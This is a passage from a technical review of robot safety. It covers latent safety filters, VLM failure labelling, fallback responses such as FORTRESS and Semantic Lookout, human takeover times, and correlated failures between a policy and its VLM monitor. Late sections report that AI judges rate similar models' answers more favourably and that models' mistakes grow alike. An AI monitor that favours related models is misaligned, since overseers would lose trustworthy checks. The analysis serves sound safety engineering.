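In the hardware test, a robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,000 runs of random motion, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. The team then deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. That policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which lost a single sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

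The same filter prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the tablecloth was black, but not when the bag was swapped for classic or peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. Each test replayed a single unsafe motion, so the results are only indicative and can't establish a failure rate.

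Other teams have extended the approach. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tested filters that used a camera, LiDAR or both on a Unitree G1 humanoid walking near a bin. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) addresses abrupt switches between policies. A margin trained as a yes-or-no classifier makes the safety value jump, which rules out gentle corrections. A smoother margin and a different way of training the value doubled the task-completion rate compared with filters that switch between policies.

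### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Missing data can also make a filter too optimistic. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model whose training data never showed a car entering a forbidden area. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into that area, its predicted images show the car suddenly jumping to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would let the car enter the area.

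Their filter, UNISafe, counts unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several small networks, five in the robot-arm tests, each predict the next latent state. Their disagreement, after allowing for ordinary randomness, gives an uncertainty score u. The margin then becomes

margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) }

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. When u exceeds ε, the margin is negative even if the classifier finds nothing wrong. Because this margin goes into the safety equation, the robot also avoids states from which it could not help drifting into unfamiliar territory. If even the safety policy's action has an uncertain outcome, the robot halts.

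In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random arrangements. The task policy alone failed 41% of the time, compared with 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 38% of actions and left 8% of tasks unfinished, compared with 7% and 1% for the original filter. With a second task policy, the original filter increased failures from 44% to 51%, while UNISafe reduced them to 15% but left 28% of tasks unfinished.

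In a Jenga task with a real robot arm, the team replayed 50 recorded sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell again in 82% of the replays with the original filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests what happens when the networks agree on a wrong prediction. In simulation, a car crossed a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks still agreed with each other, and the comparison filters, including UNISafe, failed to prevent a crash. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. If recent errors are large, it searches a wider neighbourhood around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds there. On the slippery patch, this filter intervened early enough to steer the car away. It needs at least a few wrong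 predictions before it can react, so it is better suited to a floor that stays slippery than to a single unexpected event.

### Changing the constraint while the robot works

These filters use a fixed definition of failure, so adding a new rule normally means training a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets a person specify the constraint with an image of the outcome to avoid, such as chocolates lying in one corner of a table. A small network called a projector converts latent states so that their cosine similarity reflects how similar the outcomes are. The margin shrinks as the current scene becomes more like the forbidden image. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one, so the filter learns to handle many constraints.

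In a simulated driving test with 50 different constraint images, AnySafe's balanced accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 96.5% for a filter trained on one fixed constraint. Without the projector, it fell to 75.5%, because similarity between raw latent states had little to do with safety. In a test on a real arm sweeping objects across a table, 30 replayed motions pushed objects towards a forbidden area. With AnySafe, the objects came closer to the area than the limit less than 2% of the time. The method assumes that the forbidden image resembles something in the world model's training data, so a picture of a fire would be of little use if the robot's recordings showed only chocolates.

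*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) states the rule in words instead, such as "avoid the milk box". This makes the rule easy to change, but the robot doesn't yet follow it reliably. The filter uses features from the VLM inside the policy π0.5. In a simulated pick-and-place task, it reduced the share of episodes with a forbidden collision from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a separate test that drove the arm straight at a forbidden object, the arm hit familiar objects 26% of the time and new ones 52% of the time.

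### Who labels the failures

None of these studies used a VLM to label failures for training its filter, although a VLM can judge images.

| Study | Labels in simulation | Labels on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Positions and angles from the simulator | The team marked images by hand |
| Seo and colleagues | The simulator's record of obstacles and dropped blocks | Failures in the team's 720 recorded Jenga runs |
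| Agrawal and colleagues | The car's position | Pixel positions of the objects |
| Tabbara and colleagues | Distances and block positions from the simulator | No real-robot test |

Nakamura and colleagues suggested that a VLM could take over the manual labelling. Tabbara and colleagues tested the idea and decided against it. They gave eleven VLMs 250 images of failures and 250 of safe moments, each with a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". Touching, moving or toppling the object counted as a failure.

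| Model | Failures labelled correctly | Safe images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |

The other five caught fewer than 10% of the failures. Short image sequences did not help, since the best model caught only 38% with them. Contact is hard to see in a flat image when one object is behind another, so the models might do better on spills or fires. The newest models might also do better, since none of the eleven is from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 generation.

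Even the best of these models would produce a poor training set. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 recorded images show a failure. At Gemini's rates, it would correctly label 564 of them, miss 436, and wrongly label 432 of the other images as failures. About 43% of its failure labels would therefore be wrong.

VLMs have had a more direct role in robot navigation. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), a person tells the robot what to avoid, and a VLM uses camera images to add the corresponding region to the failure set. The program then updates the safety controller, starting from its previous solution to save time. This filter works on a floor plan, not on latent states, so there is still little evidence on VLM labels for latent filters. One study measured the labels' accuracy, but none of the studies here measured how a robot behaves with a filter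 trained on them.

A small example shows why a few wrong labels can matter. A cart moves along nine positions. Positions 1 to 3 are level, so it can stop there. Positions 4 and 5 slope downwards, and the cart rolls forward one position per step whatever it does. Position 6 is a level landing where it can stop again, and positions 7 and 8 slope down into a pit at position 9. The margin is 1 for a safe label and −1 for a failure, with no discount. With correct labels, the value of position 8 is

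V(8) = min{ 1, V(9) } = min{ 1, −1 } = −1

The same calculation makes position 7 unsafe. Position 6 is safe because the cart can stay there.

| Labels | Positions the filter treats as safe |
|---|---|
| All correct | 1 to 6 |
| Failure at 9 missed | 1 to 9 |
| False failure at 6 | 1 to 3 |

The missed label makes the pit and the slope above it look safe, so the filter never intervenes. The false label, perhaps from a shadow that looked like a spill, rules out the landing and the slope leading to it, so the cart can't leave the first level stretch. In both cases, two of the three wrongly classified positions had correct labels, but the safety equation carried the error back to them.

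A classifier trained on thousands of labelled images can average out isolated labelling mistakes, but not consistent ones, such as those of a VLM that never recognises contact behind an object. UNISafe's uncertainty score probably offers little protection against these either, because failures that were recorded but mislabelled as safe are familiar to the world model. The score did compensate well for missing failures in Seo and colleagues' driving test. When the training data contained no failures, UNISafe's balanced accuracy was 84%, while the original filter's was 50%, no better than guessing.

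### When the latent state leaves out the hazard

A latent safety filter can fail even with correct labels if the encoder discards what the labels describe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) studied this with a simulated ball in a maze. In each episode, a block stood in the ball's way and was visible in the camera images. The team made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter using the world model's ordinary latent states made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, because the encoder had learned to support predictions of the next latent state and had discarded information about the block.

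If a filter can't distinguish a scene where an action is safe from one where it is hazardous, it has to accept the action in both or refuse it in both. To measure how often this happens, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the hazardous action only by refusing all ten. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of all safe actions that lie in cells containing at least one hazardous action.

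This sets a minimum because, to accept no recorded hazard, such a filter must refuse every cell that contains one, and the safe actions in those cells are exactly the ones the overlap counts. A trained classifier can draw finer distinctions within a cell, so its refusal rate can be lower. The overlap is mainly useful for comparing encoders before building a filter.

The team compared three designs, each calibrated to accept about 2% of hazards.

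| Latent states the filter uses | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model's, trained with safety labels as well | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder's, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder. The other two filters had slightly lower collision rates, partly because they stopped the ball so often. The results come from one maze and one world model, but they are good evidence for giving the safety filter its own encoder.

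They also show that an average can hide failures on one type of hazard. The first filter met its 2% target but accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Most hazards in the test came from the walls, which never moved, so the filter could predict those from the ball's position and speed alone.

### What the filter guarantees

An exact solution to the safety equation would guarantee that, inside the world model, the safety policy could avoid every state the classifier labels a failure when starting from any latent state with a positive value. Nakamura and colleagues describe this as an assurance that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Extending the guarantee to the real robot would require the latent state to retain the hazard, the classifier to recognise it and the predictions to match what happens. Reinforcement learning also finds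 only an approximate solution. Nakamura and colleagues state that their working filter has no formal assurance because these errors can combine.

The later studies add statistical bounds, most of which cover one component. UNISafe's bound covers false alarms but not misses, as does a threshold set from successful runs. AnySafe's bound covers the similarity measure, but the filter applies the resulting threshold to an uncalibrated safety value. Cao and Bansal bound the share of time steps on which the prediction error exceeds their filter's allowance, not the share of runs that end in a crash.

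The bound from Mootz and colleagues comes closest to describing the robot's behaviour. If the ball starts in a state from which braking would keep it safe, the chance that the filter accepts a hazardous action is at most 2%. This assumes that braking works as it did in the tests and that new hazards resemble those used for calibration. The calibration hazards came from random pushes, whereas a planner chooses its actions to reach a goal. The team leaves that difference to future work. The bound also applies to each hazardous proposal separately, so the risk over a shift grows with the number of them.

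## Choosing among stopping, slowing, moving away and calling a person

A latent safety filter picks its own evasive action, but most robots need a separate rule for what to do after an alarm. The usual rule is to stop, which in some situations is the most dangerous choice.

A drone falls if it cuts its motors, and it can hover only until its battery runs low. A two-legged robot that freezes in mid-step will probably topple, because its weight is already moving towards a foot that has not landed. If an arm stops while holding a hot pan over someone, the pan stays above them, and cutting the power may make the gripper drop it.

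In November 2026, a driverless taxi became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, the gates were down and the warning lights were flashing when the car reversed through the gate arm to get clear. This damaged the barrier, but no train hit the car. Driving into a barrier is normally a mistake, but the alternative was to stay on the tracks.

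A stopped car can also endanger people outside it. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new requirements for licences and emergency response plans, introduced after robotaxis blocked first responders.

### A ladder of responses

Stronger responses generally need more information from the monitor.

| Response | What the monitor must supply | When it can do harm |
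|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A yes or no | The robot is already too close, or fast traffic is behind it |
| Stop or hold position | A yes or no, and a severity that justifies stopping | The robot is on a crossing, in mid-step or low on battery |
| Move away | The location of the hazard | The route or destination contains another hazard |
| Call a person | The cause, in a few words | Nobody answers in time |

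A fast detector's score only indicates whether something is wrong, so the slow reasoner usually has to estimate how severe the problem is. The robot can locate the problem by combining an object detector with depth readings. Knowing the cause helps a person decide what to do, and it can change which way the robot should go. For example, a boat should move away from a fire but may need to stay near a person in the water.

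The robot can combine these responses as information arrives. It might slow down as soon as the fast detector reports a possible problem, then move away once it has located the hazard, and call a person while it moves. The choice also depends on facts that the control software already has, such as whether a legged robot has a foot in the air or a car is on a crossing, so the VLM need not infer them from an image.

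### A fixed table, approved options or new goals

The simplest way to choose is a table that assigns a response to each class of hazard. The lookup takes almost no time, and engineers can test every row. But the table has to account for the robot's situation, since a burning vehicle ahead is a reason for a car to stop on an ordinary road but to reverse if it is on a level crossing. With 20 hazard classes and 10 situations, the table has 200 entries. It also needs a default for unlisted hazards.

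A VLM can pick from responses that engineers have approved, as in AESOP, which uses fixed recovery sets. It can then handle a hazard the engineers didn't list, as long as one of the approved responses suits it. Engineers can check each response in advance, but not every situation in which the model might choose it.

A VLM can also propose new goals for a planner to check, such as a roof that no engineer has marked as a landing site. This gives the robot more fallback options but makes the check harder, because a planner that checks only geometry would accept a flat roof full of people.

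### FORTRESS

FORTRESS (Ganai et al., 2025) uses a VLM to propose goals and gives the planner a way to recognise semantic hazards. It relies on another component to trigger the fallback. Because large models are slow, it does most of its reasoning before anything goes wrong.

Engineers first write general strategies, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car. During normal operation, a VLM called Molmo marks matching points in the camera image. The program uses depth readings to convert these points into 3D positions and stores them as possible goals.

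A language model then lists failure modes that the robot might meet in that environment, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". An embedding model converts each failure mode φ, along with a collection of safe scene descriptions, into embeddings. The program measures the distance between a description e and a failure mode as

d(e, φ) = 1 − cos(e, φ)

Each failure mode has its own threshold, Δ, which is the largest distance from the failure mode that keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the safe descriptions at or beyond it. Any description closer than Δ counts as a hazard. With 20 safe descriptions and an α of 5%, at least 19 must be at or beyond Δ, so Δ is the second-smallest distance. If the two safe descriptions closest to "High Temperature" are a chimney at 0.30 and a sunlit roof at 0.42, Δ is 0.42. A burning roof at 0.25 then counts as a hazard, and a garden at 0.60 does not. The chimney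 also counts as a hazard, which is the one false alarm that α allows.

To turn these thresholds into regions to avoid, the program describes the objects within a fixed radius of a point x and calculates

hazard at x = Δ − d(description near x, φ)

A point is off limits if the result is positive for any failure mode. A burning roof therefore gets a buffer around it, which was 4 metres in simulation.

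After an alarm, the planner grows a tree of possible paths from the robot's position towards a stored goal and discards branches that enter an avoidance region. It aims to minimise the worst hazard value on the path, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for a short dangerous one. If it finds no safe path, it tries another goal or strategy.

Ganai and colleagues prove that the robot will reach its goal without entering an avoidance region if the planner finds a path that leaves enough room for steering errors and uses small enough steps. The proof does not cover a hazard that the object detector misses or that the embeddings place too far from every failure mode.

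The team tested the hazard check on written scenes for boats and cars, and on objects that an ANYmal robot detected in a room under construction. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Method | Boat scenes | Car scenes | ANYmal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| About ten failure modes, Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| About ten failure modes, Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| About ten failure modes, OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
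| Similarity to the word "Safe", best embeddings | 56% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 76% | 86% | 85% |

The best score in each column is at least 90%, but each comes from a different embedding model. A team that chose OpenAI's embeddings because of the car results would have got 66% on the ANYmal. Questioning a model directly also caught more of the real hazards. On the ANYmal data, o3-mini caught 95% of the hazards and flagged 20% of the safe descriptions, while the best version of FORTRESS caught 82% and flagged 2%.

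The hazard check has a clearer advantage in speed. It took 0.011 seconds on the team's drone, while the directly prompted models took 0.49 to 3.23 seconds per question. A planner has to check many points along each path, so even a more accurate current model would probably be too slow.

| Step on the drone | Mean time | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding goals | 5.82 s | Before the alarm |
| Listing failure modes | 3.68 to 15.65 s, depending on the model | Before the alarm |
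| Setting thresholds | 3.91 or 5.43 s, depending on the embeddings | Before the alarm |
| Checking for hazards | 0.011 s | After the alarm |
| Planning a path | 1.28 s | After the alarm |

A drone flying at 1.5 metres per second would cover nearly 2 metres during the average planning time, so it still needs to slow down or hover first.

In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS planned a safe landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. A planner based on AESOP, given the same goals but no semantic regions to avoid, chose landings near a fire engine or a rooftop party. Another planner kept 4 metres from every detected object, harmless or not, and often found no route. In a demonstration with a real drone, FORTRESS landed on a garden roof and avoided roofs with a fire, parked vehicles or signs of construction work.

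Stored goals can go out of date, since people may walk onto a roof after Molmo has marked it as empty. In simulation, the drone reduced this risk by repeating object detection and planning as it approached. But the avoidance regions have a fixed radius, so the buffer around a fire is the same size in still air as in a strong wind.

### A harbour vessel with sixteen choices

Boats can often hold position safely, so a VLM is worth using only if it improves on that. Christensen and colleagues tested this with Semantic Lookout, which chooses a manoeuvre for a 5-metre research vessel after an alert and until a human takes over. This limited role follows the draft international code for autonomous ships.

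After an alert, a program finds the water in one camera image and draws at most 15 straight, numbered paths across it, leaving a margin around obstacles. Option 0 is to hold position. The VLM describes the hazard, its implications and a suitable action, then picks an option by number. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot, about 0.5 metres per second, without querying the model again.

The 40 test scenes were split evenly among diver-down flags, people in the water, fires and signs such as "keep out". The fires and signs were AI edits to real images. For each scene, at least 11 people marked the options they found acceptable, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them marked it. The best setup queried GPT-5 three times with low reasoning effort and used the majority answer.

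| Scenes | GPT-5's choice acceptable | Path farthest to starboard (right) acceptable | Holding position acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Diver-down flag | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Person in the water | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Sign | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All scenes | 68% | 50% | 45% |
| 95% interval for all scenes | 52–80% | 35–65% | 31–60% |

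The intervals overlap, and GPT-5 with low effort was the best of 21 model setups on these same scenes, so its lead may be partly luck. Based on the results by hazard type, a simple fixed table that sent the boat to starboard for flags and people in the water, and held position for fires and signs, would have chosen an acceptable action in 27 of the 40 scenes, the same number as GPT-5. However, that table benefits from hindsight and assumes that something else identifies the hazard correctly. It would also have picked one of the raters' favourite options in only 13 scenes, compared with 19 for GPT-5.

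The models were better at describing hazards than at choosing paths. GPT-5, with low reasoning effort, graded all the descriptions from 0 to 1, with half the marks for recognising the hazard and the rest for its implications and a sensible action. This included grading its own descriptions, which may have favoured GPT-5. The five setups with the best trade-offs between speed and quality took 6 to 59 seconds and scored between 0.83 and 0.87. Going from 30 to 59 seconds brought no improvement. The scores are not directly comparable with the acceptance rates, because only descriptions could earn partial credit.

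Choosing a path is hard partly because a phrase such as "keep well clear of the flag" doesn't specify a route, so the model has to work out from a flat image which numbered line stays far enough away. The best route may not be among the options, since all the paths were straight and started ahead of the boat. The prompt also told the model to hold position if uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 for its descriptions, but for every type of hazard its choices had the same acceptance rate as holding position, probably because it nearly always held position.

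In the worst quarter of answers, models often missed the hazard but still gave generic advice such as "slow down". That quarter included 64% of the answers about diver flags and 1% of those about fires. Models often mistook the small flag for a buoy or clutter.

For the fire scenes, the team simulated where each choice would take the boat. After a minute, GPT-5's paths had taken it 3.5 metres farther from the fire on average, while keeping the current course had brought it 4.3 metres closer. GPT-5's results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther away, so a few scenes account for much of the average.

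The team then ran the system five times on the water with a diver-down flag and raised each alarm by hand. GPT-5, now with medium effort, took about 30 seconds to choose. At its normal speed of 2 knots, the boat would travel about 31 metres in that time. All five operators took over by joystick and steered safely to the dock, but several were unsure whether the system was steering the boat or only suggesting a route, and they found its explanations too long to read during the manoeuvre.

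### Wrong severity judgements

A model that mistakes a diver-down flag for a buoy also underestimates how severe the hazard is, because it treats a warning of danger to people as a harmless marker. Neither Ganai and colleagues nor Christensen and colleagues measured severity judgements separately, but an invented example shows how accurate these judgements need to be.

Suppose a warehouse cart detects liquid on the floor and can either slow down or stop. The table gives the cost of each response.

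| Response | The liquid is water | The liquid is a flammable solvent |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 1 | 50 |
| Stop | 3 | 5 |

If p is the probability that the liquid is solvent, stopping is better when

3 × (1 − p) + 5 × p < 1 × (1 − p) + 50 × p

which is true when p is above 2/47, or about 4%. So if more than 4% of the spills that the monitor labels "minor" are really solvent, the cart should stop for those as well, and the label is no longer useful for this choice. A team should therefore measure how often serious hazards receive a low severity.

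Overestimating severity can also do harm. For example, an arm that stops abruptly while holding hot liquid may spill it. When the monitor's estimate of severity is uncertain, the robot should start with a response that is reasonable whether the problem is minor or serious, such as slowing down smoothly, and use the extra time to check the scene again.

### When no answer comes

Semantic Lookout holds position and notifies the operator if the VLM times out, gives an invalid answer or has no safe path to choose from. This default is reasonable in a calm harbour, but holding position was acceptable in only one of the ten diver-flag scenes, so a default response needs as much scrutiny as any other choice.

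A person who is called may not respond. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a driving simulator that follows a fixed schedule when this happens. The car prompts the driver to take over, sounds a warning every five seconds and makes the warning continuous after 25 seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over after 30 seconds, a continuous alarm sounds and the car comes to a standstill. A real car would also need to use those 30 seconds to reach a safe place to stop.

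In remote operation, the vehicle usually starts its fallback before a person takes over. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a car that notifies a remote operator while already carrying out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The operator connects, assesses the scene and normally takes over once the car is standing still. If the car has stopped somewhere safe, a slow reply causes a delay rather than a crash.

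A drone cannot hover indefinitely, so it needs a plan for what to do after hovering. It could first hover and call an operator, then fly to a checked landing site if nobody replies, and land while it still has enough battery to try a second site.

These schedules also have to work when many robots call for help at the same time, as Waymo's taxis did during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, which a remote operator may need to reach a car. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and park so it could return the cars to their depots in waves. Stanford CIS points out that clearing a jam of robotaxis may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

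### How long a person needs to take over

A driver sitting in the car often reacts within a few seconds, but reaction times vary too much for the average to be a good basis for a deadline. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis that found an average of 2.72 seconds across studies, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

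Some drivers respond much more slowly than most. In one study in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need about 8 seconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car covers 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 222 metres in 8. At that point, the driver has only begun to steer or brake and may not yet understand the situation.

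Allowing much more time is not always better. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer, but say this needs more research.

Remote operators generally need longer, because they may be watching something else or may have to walk to the controls. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments with inland vessels in which a takeover could be expected to take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. They also cite a survey that suggests several minutes for merchant ships. Their own sea runs provide no measurement of takeover time, because the team brought each operator to the controls only after the VLM had chosen a manoeuvre.

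A VLM that responds in 6 seconds can therefore be useful while an operator prepares to take over, but one that takes 59 seconds may respond after the operator has done so. The operator's workload also matters, since people in another experiment cited by Christensen and colleagues performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one. Having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 also affected how well they took over.

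## When the monitor and the policy share a model

Every response to an alarm, from slowing down to calling a person, depends on the monitor detecting a problem the policy failed to handle. The monitor is less likely to detect it if it shares a model, training data or a camera with the policy. When one cause makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

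### A spill that neither one detects

Suppose clear cleaning fluid has leaked across a warehouse aisle. A wheeled robot approaches, and its policy and its VLM monitor both receive images from the front camera. Under diffuse lighting, the wet floor looks almost the same as the dry floor around it. The policy plans to drive straight ahead. The monitor classifies the floor as dry and returns "continue", so the robot keeps going until its wheels slip, which a faster model or a better fallback would not have prevented.

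The cause could lie in anything the two have in common.

| What they share | How both miss the spill | What might still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the camera | The image contains almost no trace of the liquid. | Another viewpoint or another kind of sensor |
| The vision encoder | The image shows a faint reflection, but the encoder discards it. | A model with a different encoder |
| The base VLM, fine-tuned twice | The encoder keeps the reflection, but both models treat it as polished floor. | A model with different pretraining |
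| The training data | Two separately built models both learned from images with few clear spills. | Training examples of clear spills |

A team can easily give the monitor and the policy the same base model by accident if it fine-tunes one copy of a VLM to output motions and another to judge danger. The driving monitor that Runwal and colleagues tested is derived from Qwen2.5-VL, so it would share a base with any policy built on that model. A shared encoder is a particular concern because it can discard information about a hazard that both the monitor and the policy need, as the world model's encoder discarded the block in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues.

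### What correlation does to the risk

Take a large set of hazardous scenes. The policy mishandles a fraction p of them, and the monitor misses the hazard in a fraction q. If the fallback always works, harm occurs only when both fail:

P(both fail) = p × q + ρ × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two failures, which is 0 if they are independent. With p at 5% and q at 10%, independence gives 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is

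0.005 + 0.5 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.038

or about 3.8%, more than seven times as high.

| Correlation | Both fail | Share of the policy's failures that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 100% |

The monitor has 90% recall in every row, but in the last row it adds no protection because it catches only hazards that the policy would have handled anyway. A team therefore needs to know the monitor's recall on the scenes where its own policy fails. If the team ran both on the same 1,000 hazards, the policy would fail on about 50. If the monitor missed around 5 of those, it would be reasonable to assume that the two fail independently, but if it missed 38, it would add little protection.

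### Separate development does not ensure separate mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before VLMs. Some critical systems ran several programs written by different people for the same job, on the theory that the programs would rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this theory. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference version.

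Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 such inputs if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had not copied from each other, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. A spill of clear liquid may cause similar shared errors in vision models, because it is hard to detect no matter who trains the model.

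Knight and Leveson's experiment used students and one small program. They concluded that calculations that assume versions fail independently can overstate reliability, but not that multiple versions are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

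Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. A Llama VLM and a related text-only model did so 97% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

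The 60% figure measures whether two models choose the same wrong answer, so it is not an estimate of ρ. A monitor that chooses between "continue" and "hazard" has only one wrong answer to choose, so how often two models are wrong about the same case is more relevant. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that adjusts for the overlap expected from each model's accuracy. By this measure, too, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

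Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). A VLM monitor might likewise rate a policy more favorably if it is built on a related model, but this is only a guess because motor commands are so different from written answers.

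No published study seems to report how often a robot's policy and its VLM monitor fail on the same scenes, so the correlation of 0.5 above is an illustration, not an estimate. The closest evidence comes from *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026), which measured how changes of robot, camera and lighting shift the features in a policy's own encoder. For the policy X-VLA, bigger shifts in the wrist camera's features went with bigger losses in success, with a correlation of −0.76 across 63 setups. The correlation was much weaker for the external camera, at −0.38, even though rotating that camera harmed the task more. Neither camera's feature shift is enough for a monitor, because the encoder shift missed physical failures.

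### Why a monitor might read the policy's own features

Despite these risks, a monitor built on the policy's internal features is still useful because it saves computing time and the features can reveal problems that a camera cannot, such as the policy selecting the action to close the gripper before detecting that the cup is within reach.

*SAFE* feeds the features from a VLA's last layer into a network of only one or two layers, which produces a failure score at each step and adds less than a millisecond. The team trained the network on successful and failed runs, labelled only by outcome. In one policy, the features from failing runs clustered together even across different tasks, which suggested that a single detector could cover many tasks.

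Across four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, SAFE had an average AUC of 0.78 on tasks it had not trained on, ranging from 0.73 to 0.85. Comparing the same features with stored successes and failures gave 0.74. For the two policies that output tokens, token probabilities gave only 0.54 to 0.62, so the features contain considerably more information about failure than those probabilities do.

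SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, even the normal steps before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* addresses this weakness by training its detector to find the steps that distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The paper reports 13.1% higher accuracy than a VLM-based monitor, at more than 2,000 times the speed.

Changed conditions are a harder test because they can alter the features that both the policy and the detector depend on. Rajaprakash and colleagues used varied runs to improve an existing detector, SAFE, producing SAFECAST. The table compares the two detectors under changed conditions, using F1 averaged over nine threshold settings.

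| Policy | Flag every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On the real arm, with both policies, SAFE did worse than flagging every run. The score for flagging every π0 run implies that about 58% of them failed, so SAFE's F1 of 0.41 suggests that it missed most of those failures. This would be expected if the changes disrupted the policy and the detector together, but the study did not test this. SAFECAST helped in all four cases, but the scores are averaged over many thresholds, so they don't give the false-alarm rate a robot would have in use.

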